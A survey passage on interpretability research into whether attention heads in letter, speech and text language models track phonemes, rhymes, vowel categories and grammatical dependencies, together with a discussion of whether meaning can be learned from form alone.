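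A head that passes may still have learned separate preferences for particular pairs of letters. The first block is the best place to check, because the vectors there contain little besides the letter and its position. A head's query and key matrices there give a 26 by 26 table of scores for the lower-case letters. The researcher can estimate a vowel direction from "a", "e", "i" and "o", then see whether it also predicts the scores for "u". With only five vowels, one success could be luck, so the researcher can also compare the division into vowels and consonants with the other 65,779 ways to pick five letters out of 26. If the head uses the category, that division should account for the scores better than nearly all the others, including those that pick equally common letters. The same calculation should include the space and "y", because of where the hidden Markov model put them.

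Finally, the researcher intervenes by swapping the category part of a key and by removing the vowel-consonant pairing from the scores on ordinary text. If other heads could be compensating, the researcher can repeat the removal in all heads that showed an excess.

The most likely result is probably a previous-letter head whose apparent preference for consonants disappears after controlling for distance. Elhage and colleagues found positional heads in very small models, and predicting the alternation of vowels and consonants requires little more. A head might instead still attend more to consonants after that correction but fail on "u", a vowel left out when finding the vowel direction. In that case, it has learned specific pairs of letters. Karpathy's explanation would be true of a head that treats the left-out "u" like the other vowels and whose predictions get worse when the vowel-consonant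 pairing is removed.

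## Which speech sounds attend to which in models trained on audio

Researchers have measured how much attention one class of sound gives to another in speech models, which nobody reported for the Shakespeare and Nietzsche models. Some heads favour hissing sounds, nasals or silence. Many more attend to whatever is nearby, which can look like a preference for particular sounds, as it did with letters.

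### Frames and phonemes

A speech model cuts a recording into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. It describes each frame by a list of numbers, such as the energy in 80 frequency bands, and uses the frames in place of tokens. A phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish words, like the first sounds of "sip" and "zip", and usually lasts several frames.

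To study attention between phonemes, researchers need to know which phoneme each frame belongs to. In TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud by 630 people, experts marked where each sound starts and ends. For larger collections, researchers use a forced aligner, a program that takes a recording and its transcript, looks up each word's pronunciation, and estimates when each sound starts and ends.

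Many speech models are trained without these labels. They learn to reconstruct hidden stretches of audio from the rest. Unlike the letter models, they can attend to later frames as well as earlier ones.

### Phoneme relation maps

Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, trained three models in this way on English audiobooks and introduced the phoneme relation map. For each head, they add up the attention that runs from frames of phoneme A to frames of phoneme B, then compare the total with what even attention would give:

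share(A, B) = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, for frames i in A and j in B, averaged over all recordings

map(A, B) = (share(A, B) − even(A, B)) / even(A, B)

Here T is the number of frames in a recording, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from frame i to frame j, and even(A, B) is the proportion of all frame pairs that run from A to B. Suppose three of a recording's ten frames are "s" and two are "a". If attention were spread evenly, the share running from "s" to "a" would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If each "s" frame instead gives half its attention to the "a" frames, the share is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the map shows (0.15 − 0.06) / 0.06 = 1.5. A value of 0 means no preference, and −1 means no attention.

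The heads fell into three groups. Diagonal heads attend to nearby frames. Vertical heads attend to the same few places in a recording from every frame, which appears as vertical lines when the attention pattern is plotted. Global heads spread their attention widely. Yang and colleagues sorted the heads by measuring how far away each one attends, how consistently it attends to the same places across frames, and how evenly it spreads its attention from each frame.

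Maps of the vertical and global heads show which sounds each head attended to, with eight heads picked out as examples. One head attended from silence to silence and from speech to speech. Another attended from silence to speech, and from speech to silence and the sounds "ch" and "sh". A third attended to other occurrences of the current phoneme, while a fourth gave them little attention. Of the remaining four, one attended mainly to silence, one gave silence little attention, one attended mainly to "ch", "j", "s" and "sh", and one gave little attention to "s" and "sh".

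These last four preferences barely depend on the current sound, so they don't fit Karpathy's vowel example. The same was true of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that generally favoured names. The first four do depend on the current sound, but only on whether two frames match or whether someone is speaking. Yang and colleagues describe none of the eight as linking vowels to consonants.

*Self-Attentional Acoustic Models* (Sperber, Niehues and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study, has the same limitation. It shows which sounds receive attention but not which sounds the attention comes from, because it averages over all the attending frames. The researchers trained a speech recogniser on 200 hours of TED talks and correlated the attention each frame received with the phoneme it contained. Of the eight heads in the first layer, two responded most to hissing sounds such as "s" and "z", one to silence,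 and one to a mixture that included the nasals "m", "n" and "ng". The researchers call this division of labour linguistically plausible, although they removed four phonemes that did not fit the categories.

Some diagonal heads also seemed to follow phonemes. Their attention formed blocks whose edges matched phoneme boundaries. Yang and colleagues used one hand-picked head from each model to locate boundaries, and the best scored 80.0 on a standard measure, compared with 76.7 for ordinary audio features. This is weak evidence that the heads represent phoneme categories, because a boundary is often an abrupt change in the sound. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tested two speech models at successive stages of training. Probes could locate phoneme boundaries from the earliest stages, whereas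 phoneme identity emerged during training.

### How much closeness explains

Phoneme relation maps correct for how common each sound is but not for the distance between sounds. Suppose "t" fills 5 percent of all frames, but 20 percent of the frames that come 100 milliseconds after an "s", because English has many words like "stop" and "best". A head that always attends 100 milliseconds ahead would score (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 3 for "s" to "t" without distinguishing any sounds. Yang and colleagues avoid the most serious cases by leaving out the diagonal heads. A complete correction would subtract each head's average attention at every distance, as in the proposed test for letter models.

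Nearby audio matters most in these models. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured how much a tiny change to the input at one moment alters a model's vector at another. In HuBERT, a widely used speech model, this influence fell sharply with distance, at roughly the same rate before and after the current frame. A probe reading phonemes from HuBERT got 11.9 percent of them wrong when the model had the whole recording, and 12.5 percent wrong when its input extended only 0.4 seconds ahead. Sperber and colleagues lowered their recogniser's word error rate from 17.5 to 16.2 percent by restricting attention to a window of five steps. Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues, in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, also found local, diagonal attention patterns in a model that translates speech.

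*Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) presents a model trained on 17,000 hours of audio in 40 languages, mostly Indian. The researchers adapted it to recognise Hindi speech, then added up the attention between phonemes in a few sample sentences. Most heads attended to the next phoneme, the previous phoneme or the nearest silence. The silences may look more important than they are, because adding up attention across frames favours long sounds. A head that attends equally to all frames would give a 20-frame pause four times as much attention as a 5-frame consonant.

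*Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Shim, Choi and Sung, 2022) uses a similar map to examine a 16-layer recogniser. The map leaves out attention between frames in the same uninterrupted stretch of a phoneme, so a long "s" attending to itself does not count. In the lower eight layers, related consonants still attended strongly to each other: "b" and "p", "g" and "k", "s" and "z", and the three nasals. English speakers rarely put "b" next to "p" or "s" next to "z", so these pairings are hard to attribute to heads simply attending to neighbouring sounds. The upper eight layers attended mostly to nearby frames.

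The pattern is stronger than closeness alone would predict, but the model may not compute it from the sounds' category. "S" and "z" sound alike, so a head that compares the raw sound of two frames would link them without representing any class of consonants. Shim and Sung (2022), in *Similarity and Content-based Phonetic Self Attention for Speech Recognition*, distinguish attention based on similarity from attention based on content, and propose a mechanism that computes them separately. The links between related consonants look similarity-based, and the heads that favour "s" from every position look content-based. Swapping only the category part of a key, as Lee and colleagues did with fruits and animals, could show whether either kind uses a phoneme class.

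Sperber and colleagues suggest that heads average matching sounds across a recording, which would smooth out variation in how a speaker pronounces them. In the recogniser that Shim and colleagues examined, a probe identified the phoneme in 53.8 percent of frames before the first attention layer and 81.7 percent after the eighth. This increase fits the suggestion but doesn't confirm it, because the layers also contain other components that combine neighbouring frames.

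Attention to nearby frames can also carry phoneme categories. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* that the vector for a single frame contains features of the previous, current and next phoneme. To find the direction for "the previous sound is voiced", they averaged the vectors of frames that follow voiced sounds, such as "z", and subtracted the average for frames that follow unvoiced ones, such as "s". This direction was nearly at right angles to the one for "the current sound is voiced", so the model can represent the two features separately. Features switched roles, such as from next to current, at the phoneme boundary rather than at a fixed distance in time.

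The findings of Choi and colleagues would fit heads that attend to a frame based on its position and pass on its phoneme category through the OV circuit, though they did not examine individual heads. A phoneme relation map does not measure the OV circuit.

Speech models can use more distant sounds when the task requires it. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, and only other words show which spelling is right. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) found that some recognisers carry information about the correct spelling from articles and pronouns to the ambiguous word. *Aligner-Encoders* (Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser that moves information from its position in the audio to its position in the transcript. This alignment is visible in the attention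 weights of one layer.

### Removing heads

Yang and colleagues also removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero, starting with the most diagonal, the most vertical or the most global. They then tested how well the model's vectors supported audio reconstruction, phoneme identification and speaker recognition. Removing just 24 diagonal heads made performance on all three tasks much worse. Removing vertical or global heads slightly improved phoneme identification, and they could remove more than half of all heads without losing performance.

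The heads with the clearest preferences for particular phonemes were not the most helpful for identifying phonemes. These vertical heads mattered more for recognising the speaker. Yang and colleagues suspect that some heads avoid silence because silent frames contain little information about a voice. If so, "attends to everything except silence" would accurately describe the pattern, but its purpose would be unrelated to phonemes.

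Shams, Gessinger and Carson-Berndsen (2024), in *Uncovering Syllable Constituents in the Self-Attention-Based Speech Representations of Whisper*, removed one head at a time from two small versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They had trained probes to tell whether a sound belonged to the start, the vowel or the end of its syllable. In the first layer they distinguished "temporal" heads, which attend to nearby frames, from "phone-based" heads, which attend to selected sounds. One head in each model did both. The probes' accuracy depended strongly on which kind they removed:

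| Head removed from the first layer | Multilingual model | English-only model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| A phone-based head | 83.0–87.4% | 82.1–89.1% |
| A temporal head | 65.2–72.0% | 65.9–71.9% |
| The head that did both | 45.2% | 53.9% |

Removing a head from any later layer lowered probe performance by at most 3.5 points. The probes were trained on the intact model, so part of any drop may come from giving them unfamiliar vectors. The result also depends on what the probe is trained to distinguish. In the English-only model, removing one phone-based head clearly impaired a second probe's ability to tell vowels from consonants and silence. The first probe targeted the same sounds, but it could still identify the vowel at the centre of a syllable almost as well as before.

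### Turkish vowel harmony

Yang and colleagues found global heads the least important, but their models had learned only from English. In Turkish, sounds further apart depend on each other through vowel harmony, a rule that makes the vowel of a suffix match the vowel before it. For example, "pul" ("stamp") becomes "pulun" ("of the stamp"), while "el" ("hand") becomes "elin" ("of the hand"). Speakers pronounce "u" with rounded lips and the tongue towards the back, and both "e" and "i" with unrounded lips and the tongue towards the front. A model could therefore reconstruct a hidden suffix vowel better by attending to the earlier vowel and skipping the consonant in between.

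Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, studied small models with three layers of 12 attention heads each. They trained one model on 108 hours of Turkish and compared it with existing models trained on English. They expected more attention between vowels in the Turkish model, but the phoneme relation maps showed no clear difference. In both languages, phonemes attended mainly to themselves.

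Vowel harmony is learnable in principle. *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Vowel Harmony* (2023) reports that, in every harmony language in its sample, vowels that followed the rule were significantly easier for neural language models trained on word lists to predict than vowels that broke it. But Gopinath and Rodriguez's maps could easily have missed a head that tracks harmony, because they averaged all 12 heads in the last layer. If one head gave other vowels an extra 20 percentage points of attention, the average would rise by less than two. Their Turkish phoneme labels were also noisy. And in an intact recording the suffix vowel is audible, so a model has little need to infer it from the vowel before.

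Their scores for the types of attention also call for caution, because the English recordings were longer than the Turkish ones. Both scores use entropy, which is log T for attention spread evenly over a recording of length T, and so grows with length. On average, the Turkish heads were less global (4.49, against 5.56 for English) and more vertical (−5.85, against −6.92). Both differences are 1.07. With natural logarithms, identical heads would produce that difference if the English recordings were about 2.9 times as long.

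Gopinath and Rodriguez then trained a simple classifier on each model's vectors to identify phonemes:

| Model trained on | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| English, 960 hours | 72.9% | 48.6% |
| English, 100 hours | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Turkish, 108 hours | 47.5% | 49.9% |

The 24-point gap on English suggests that the models learned something specific to their language. However, the English test recordings came from the same collection the English models were trained on, so familiarity with the voices and recording conditions could explain part of the gap. On Turkish, the Turkish model led by less than a point, perhaps because noisy labels kept every model below 50 percent.

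When Gopinath and Rodriguez masked all the attention heads, accuracy fell from 71.5 to about 39 percent for English, but only from 49.9 to about 44.6 percent for Turkish. Attention added only about five points for Turkish, so this test could show only a small benefit from harmony. In both languages, masking only the diagonal heads lowered accuracy more than masking every head. Without the diagonal heads, the remaining heads apparently misled the classifier, so the size of the drop does not measure what the diagonal heads contributed on their own.

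### Permitted sound sequences

English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". Listeners use this knowledge, so when a sound is halfway between "l" and "r", they tend to hear "r" after "t" and "l" after "s". De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, repeated this classic experiment on Wav2Vec2, a speech model, using synthetic syllables that changed from "l" to "r" in steps numbered 0 to 10. The model switched from "l" to "r" at step 4 after "t" and at step 6 after "s".

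The bias appeared around the fourth transformer layer and was usually strongest for the most ambiguous sounds, as in people. It was weaker in a version trained on audio without transcripts. The researchers found no clear bias in an untrained copy or in a copy trained on sounds other than speech, so neither the network's design nor training on audio in general explains it. Of the speech studies, this one gives the best evidence of a counterpart in people, although it tested only one pair of sounds in two synthetic voices. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema did not examine attention heads, so it is unknown whether any head carries information from the "t" or "s" to the ambiguous sound. They could test this by removing heads and checking whether the two switching points move closer together.

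In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) later studied a similar conflict between sound and expectation by intervening inside larger recognisers. They generated 700 sentences in which an unlikely word replaced a similar-sounding likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". A large version of Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the outputs of Whisper's components with the outputs those components produced for white noise. In 130 of the 153 cases, doing this in the part of the model that processes the audio made Whisper write the word the speaker had said. Expectations about words can therefore override the sound before Whisper starts to produce text. The experiment does not show whether those expectations come from attention between particular phonemes, because the researchers chose the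 sentences to test the meaning of whole phrases.

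## Rhyme and sound in models that have only read text

A language model trained only on text learns without recordings of speech. It usually does not receive separate letters either, because most of its tokens are words or parts of words. If "clean" is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, nothing in that entry shows that it rhymes with "keen". Large models can still write rhyming verse, so text must contain enough clues about how words sound, probably in poems, song lyrics, pronunciation guides and misspellings.

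The simplest rival explanation is spelling. Many English words that end in the same letters rhyme, so a model that had learned which letters each token contains could find plenty of rhymes without representing sound. Researchers can test between the two explanations using pairs like "clean" and "keen", which rhyme despite their different spellings, and "bead" and "head", which end in the same letters but don't rhyme.

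### Phonemes in Llama's word vectors

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, searched for phonemes in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They first trained a linear probe on the model's token embeddings, the vectors it looks up before any attention takes place, to identify which of 44 English phonemes a word contains. The probe gave the correct phonemes for about 96 percent of single-token words, compared with 42 percent for a probe trained on random vectors.

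Since the second probe could only memorise words or guess common phonemes, the gap between the two results is better evidence than the 96 percent. Some of the gap may come from spelling, because a probe that can recover a word's letters can often predict its phonemes. McLaughlin and colleagues did not compare their probe with one trained on letters alone.

The probe also supplied a direction for each phoneme, which let the researchers change a word's vowel before the model processed it. They asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word and altered that word's vector e:

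e′ = e + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. In one example, the word was "leet" and the new vowel was the one in "let". As c increased, the model's predictions tended to switch from words with "ee" to words with the new vowel. The model evidently uses these directions when it rhymes, but they may reflect spelling as well as sound, since words with the vowel in "let" usually contain a single "e".

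Moving a word from one vowel towards another sometimes made the model predict words with a third vowel. When the researchers moved "store" slightly towards the vowel of "let", the model predicted words with "ee", and the same happened with other words that share the vowel of "store". This is easier to explain if the vowels have stable positions relative to each other, since a path between two of them can then pass near a third. It would be odd if the model stored each vowel as an unrelated entry.

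### A head that passes on the sound of a word

To find the components that use this information, McLaughlin and colleagues patched each of the model's 512 attention heads in turn. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, such as one asking for rhymes with "clean", where it predicted "keen", and one asking for rhymes with "track", where it predicted "back". They measured how much of the full difference in preference each patch produced:

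effect = (d_patched − d_before) / (d_other − d_before)

Here d is the score of "keen" minus the score of "back". Suppose d is −6 in the "track" run and 4 in the "clean" run. If patching one head into the "track" run raises d to −1.2, the effect is (−1.2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.48. Head 13 in layer 12 had an average effect of 0.48. The next highest value was 0.19, and the mean was 0.002.

This head, which McLaughlin and colleagues call a "phoneme mover head", attends from the end of the prompt to the word that needs a rhyme. To see what it passes on, they converted its output into the tokens it makes more likely. For "plush" these included an Arabic token for "sh", for "clean" a Hindi token for "een", and for "grab" a Japanese token for "bu". None of these tokens shares a letter with the English word, so the head passes on more than spelling.

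The name describes the head's OV circuit. The word to be rhymed was in the same position in every prompt, so the head could attend to it using that position or the surrounding wording, without any information about sound.

The researchers also inspected 100 randomly chosen prompts by hand. They called the head's output coherent if five of the ten tokens it promoted most had sounds similar to the target rhyme. In 55 percent of cases, the output was coherent and the model had a correct rhyme among its ten likeliest next tokens. In 25 percent, the output was coherent but the model failed, and in 18 percent, the output was incoherent and the model failed. The model never succeeded when the output was incoherent. This could mean that the model needs the head to rhyme, or that it sometimes has poor information about how a word sounds, which would harm both the head's output and the rhyme even if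 the rhyme didn't depend on that head.

Ablation supports the second reading. Two heads in layer 14 had nearly the same attention pattern as the phoneme mover head, and the model rhymed as before while any one of the three was intact. When the researchers removed all three, it could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token. It typically wrote one letter and then the rest of a word, such as "l" followed by "ush" as a rhyme for "plush". Not all of these answers rhymed. "Lush" repeats the last letters of "plush", so the model may have copied the spelling instead, though the researchers did not test this.

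### Llama's vowel chart

Phoneticians arrange vowels by the position of the tongue. The International Phonetic Alphabet chart arranges them from front to back horizontally and from close to open vertically. The tongue is near the roof of the mouth in close vowels and lower in open ones. The "ee" of "see" is close and front, the "oo" of "food" is close and back, and the "ah" of "father" is open and back.

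McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether Llama arranges vowels in a similar way. They collected the phoneme mover head's outputs for 5,742 words and used principal component analysis to find the axes along which these outputs varied most. Then they placed the phoneme directions from their probe on those axes. Front vowels fell on one side, back vowels on the other, and central vowels in between. Within each group, most vowels were in order from close to open. Voiced consonants differed from their unvoiced partners in a consistent direction.

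A few vowels were out of place. The phonetic symbol "a" stands for an open front vowel, but the model placed it at the close end of the front vowels, and it placed the vowel of "sit" further forward than the tongue position would suggest. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that diphthongs, vowels that glide from one sound to another, are responsible. English transcriptions often write the vowel of "ride" as "a" followed by the vowel of "sit", so the two would often occur together in the English words a model learns from. The model's arrangement would then reflect which sounds occur in the same words, and only indirectly the shape of the mouth.

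The resemblance to the phonetic chart is suggestive but hard to measure. The researchers used the first and second axes for vowels and the second and third for consonants, where the patterns were clearest. Choosing among more axes makes it easier to find an orderly picture, and the researchers did not calculate how often vowels placed at random would look equally orderly.

Symbols alone can reveal such relations because related sounds often replace each other in related words. In Turkish, "kebap" becomes "kebabı" when it is the object of a sentence, with a voiced "b" in place of the unvoiced "p". Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, trained small transformers to produce word forms, written in phonetic symbols, in seven languages. The models received no audio, yet probes found features such as voicing in the vectors for individual symbols. This regularity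 disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feature labels. Vowel harmony, which the phoneme maps of the Turkish speech model did not show, was clearer in vectors that the transformers computed from the whole word.

### Attention in rhyming couplets

A request for a list of rhymes includes the word to rhyme with, but in a poem the model has to find that word itself, often a whole line earlier.

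Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied rhyme in Google's Gemma 2 9B. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model's next line ended in "every trick". The researchers took the average difference between the model's vectors for lines that rhyme with one word and lines that rhyme with another, and added it to the vector at the end of the first line. This steering made the model more likely to end the next line in "sun and rain". When the researchers patched in only the outputs of two attention heads from the steered run, they recovered 59 to 93 percent of the effect in four couplets. The two heads attended to the last word of the first line and the line break after it from every position in the second line, whatever the rhyme.

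Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a similar division of labour in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The largest one they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". As the second line nears its end, features for that stage of a line become active and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads bring back the sound, which the model represents with separate features for the vowel and the final "d". These features can respond to several spellings of a sound, which is necessary for rhyming "stayed" with "laid".

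Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether this attention matters. They picked the five heads that attended less to the end of the first line when the "near end of line" features were weakened, and redirected those heads' attention from there to the first token of the text. They used couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 percent. In the larger models it fell to about half or less. Any disturbance would cause some failures in couplets chosen this way, and the same test on five other heads would show how many. Still, the drop is large for such a narrow intervention.

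### From "gleam" to the line break after "dream"

In both Gemma and Qwen, sound determines what the heads pass on, while the structure of the couplet determines where they attend. A head in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work the other way round, with sound determining where it attends. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found it with a tool for viewing what a head does across many texts. In one of the texts that activated the head most, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head also continues literal repetitions, as an ordinary induction head does, but that can't explain this case because "gleam" had not occurred before.

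Luger and colleagues used QK attribution and a matching method for the OV circuit to work out why:

1. At the line break after "dream", a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound is active. A line break has no sound of its own, so an earlier layer must have brought this information from "dream".
2. At the second of the two tokens that make up "gleam", a feature that the researchers label "-ea sound at line end" is active.
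3. The head's query and key matrices pair these two features, which raises the attention score between "gleam" and that line break.
4. The OV circuit takes the information that the attended token is a line break and raises the probability of a line break as the next token.

This helps with rhyming verse, because a word that rhymes with the end of an earlier line probably ends its own line. The head helps to predict that the line ends after "gleam". It does not select the rhyme, since that word is already in the text.

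Of the known heads in trained models, the poetry head is the closest to Karpathy's example of a vowel attending to consonants. It attends to an earlier position because a sound feature in the query matches a sound feature in the key. Yang and colleagues' speech model also had a head that attended to other occurrences of the current phoneme, but it could do so by comparing the audio itself. Unlike Karpathy's example, the poetry head matches a vowel with the same vowel, and it attends to a line break that stands in for the word before it.

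| Model | Where the head attends | Likely reason | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | The word to be rhymed | Its place in the prompt | Phonemes |
| Gemma 2 9B | The end of the first line | The structure of the couplet | The rhyme |
| Qwen-3 | The end of the first line | The structure of the couplet | The rhyme |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A line break after a rhyming word | Matching vowel sounds | A line break |

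The evidence for the last row is the thinnest. Luger and colleagues report these attributions for a single example, and "gleam" and "dream" both end in "eam", so a feature for that spelling would explain the example as well as a feature for the sound. After a line ending in "bead", a head that matches sounds should attend to "bead" from "seed" but not from "head", whereas a head that matches spelling should do the opposite. The researchers report no such test. They also did not ablate the head or steer the two features, so it is unknown whether the model's line breaks depend on them. A single attribution can also mislead. In another head they studied, the attributions seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999, but the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

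Smaller models may lack such a head, because it can work only if the line break carries information about the sound of the word before it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced all the model's vectors at a line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme in the next line changed in only 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes can predict the coming rhyme word from the line break, but that within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families this position had a clear advantage over later ones only in the largest model. Both studies concern how a model writes the next line, so they are only indirect evidence about a head that recognises a finished rhyme.

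### Spelling inside tokens

If heads can carry the sound of a word, they might carry its spelling too. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads using a task that depends on letters, such as counting the three "i"s in "distribution". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Probes on the early layers of Qwen 2.5 3B could predict how often a letter occurs in a token with more than 90 percent accuracy, even for tokens left out of the probes' training. Accuracy was still above 80 percent at the end of the word, but fell below that at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Yet the models' answers were close to random guesses among 1, 2 and 3. The last layers lowered the probability of the correct count, and Qwen 2.5 3B answered "1" almost every time.

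Datta and colleagues found no counterpart to the phoneme mover head. Patching the attention layers restored less than 5 percent of the lost preference for the correct count, and this effect was spread over many layers. They found no head that both specialised in carrying letters to the answer and had a recognisable attention pattern.

This doesn't contradict the results on rhyme. Llama 3.2 1B can often find a rhyme, while the models in the counting study could barely count letters. If a model lacks an ability, a search for the heads behind it will probably find little. Training may explain the difference, since verse gives a model many chances to predict a rhyme, but ordinary text seldom states how many times a letter occurs in a word. A model may develop a specialised head for one property of words and not for another, even when probes can read both from its vectors.

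The counting study also gives more reason to test spelling as a rival explanation of rhyme, because it shows that tokens' vectors contain information about their letters. However, the probes recovered only how many times a letter occurs, and recognizing rhyme from spelling would require knowing which letters come last.

### Whether form alone can yield meaning

These models have learned something about sound without access to any sound, which makes them a good test case for an older argument about what text can teach. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

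M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs that belong together. When someone says "Open the window!", their intent concerns a real window. A text contains only the expressions, so in Bender and Koller's view a learner can't learn from it how to pair them with anything else.

They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and studies the messages of the two people stranded there. It becomes so good at predicting replies that it can impersonate one of the people in small talk. But it has never come across a coconut, so it could not pick one out of a set of objects. When the other person describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can only send a reply that followed similar messages in the past. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing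 useful to say.

Bender and Koller's definition of form includes pronunciation, so a model that works out from text which words rhyme has inferred spoken form from written form. They could accept this as readily as they accept that models learn grammar. Their argument still partly applies to rhyme, because sound is outside the model's training data just as the coconut is outside the cable. Llama's representation of vowels suggests that a learner can recover part of the structure of something it never had access to, including which items are similar and how they are ordered.

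Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give that structure a much larger role, arguing that the meaning of a concept comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. Few people can say what a force ultimately is, but they understand the word partly through its relation to mass and acceleration in f = ma. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online and still be a stamp, because its connection to payment, letters and delivery is what makes it one. If this is right, nobody can tell from a model's training data alone whether it has concepts. Finding out requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, as McLaughlin and colleagues did with vowels.

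However, Sukhotin's algorithm could divide letters into two groups but not identify which group contained the vowels. Similarly, a text model with a perfect vowel chart could not pick out an "ee" in a recording, because the arrangement of vowels does not reveal what any of them sounds like. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks aspects of a concept such as physical appearance, but they regard reference to real objects as one optional part of meaning. Bender and Koller regard the link to something outside language as what makes it meaning. The studies of rhyme support the claim that text can teach the structure of sound categories, but they provide no evidence about the experience of hearing.

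Researchers disagree about how much of a word's meaning can come from its relations to other words. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the argument that such relations can give a model's words meaning, even for "and", whose meaning seems to consist of little besides its relations to other words. On that view, no discovery about a model's features could settle whether its words have meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) takes a position in between. It holds that text can teach a model which concepts are similar and how they combine, but notes that some theorists think meaning also requires experience.

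*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that text contains an implicit connection to the world, because vectors learned from words can be mapped onto vectors learned from images, sounds and brain activity. Finding such a mapping requires data from both sides, and a text model has only the text. But little data may be needed, since Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a few examples were enough to align a language model's concepts with the things they refer to. The same experiment could be done with vowels by fitting a mapping between Llama's chart and recordings of a few vowels, then checking whether it places the others correctly. If the diphthong explanation is right, the mapping should misplace the open front "a".

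## Heads that follow grammar

Grammar is the easiest place to check at scale whether attention follows a category people recognise. Linguists have annotated the structure of every sentence in whole collections of newspaper articles, so researchers can score a head against thousands of these annotations instead of a few prompts of their own. Some heads score very well on particular relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. It is harder to show that a model relies on these heads to get its grammar right.

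### Dependency relations

One common way to describe a sentence is to link each word to its parent, the word that it modifies or completes. (Linguists call the parent a "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.) Each link has a label, and only one word, usually the main verb, has no parent. In "The young chef cooked fresh pasta", the links are:

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
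| The | chef | determiner |
| young | chef | adjectival modifier |
| chef | cooked | subject |
| cooked | none | root of the sentence |
| fresh | pasta | adjectival modifier |
| pasta | cooked | direct object |

Related words are often adjacent, so position is a strong rival explanation, as it was for letters and speech sounds. Someone who knew no English would find three of the five parents in this sentence by always guessing the next word.

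### BERT's heads as classifiers

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared links of this kind with BERT's attention patterns. The version they studied has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. BERT learned to fill in hidden words, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training, taking the other word that receives the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction. When BERT had split a word into several tokens, they added up the attention going to those tokens and averaged the attention coming from them.

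As a baseline, they always guessed the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best for each relation. These are some of the results on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*:

| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" → "chef" | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) |
| Direct object | "pasta" → "cooked" | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words back) |
| Possessive | "her" → "kitchen" | 80.5% | 47.7% (next word) |
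| Subject | "chef" → "cooked" | 58.5% | 45.5% (next word) |
| Noun modifier | "stock" → "market" | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |
| All relations | | 34.5% | 26.3% (next word) |

The result for direct objects is impressive because the distance between the object and its verb varies. The verb is one word back in "cooked pasta", two in "cooked fresh pasta" and four in "cooked some very fresh pasta". Guessing the verb from a fixed distance is right at most 40 percent of the time, so a head that finds it in 87 percent of cases must respond to something about the words.

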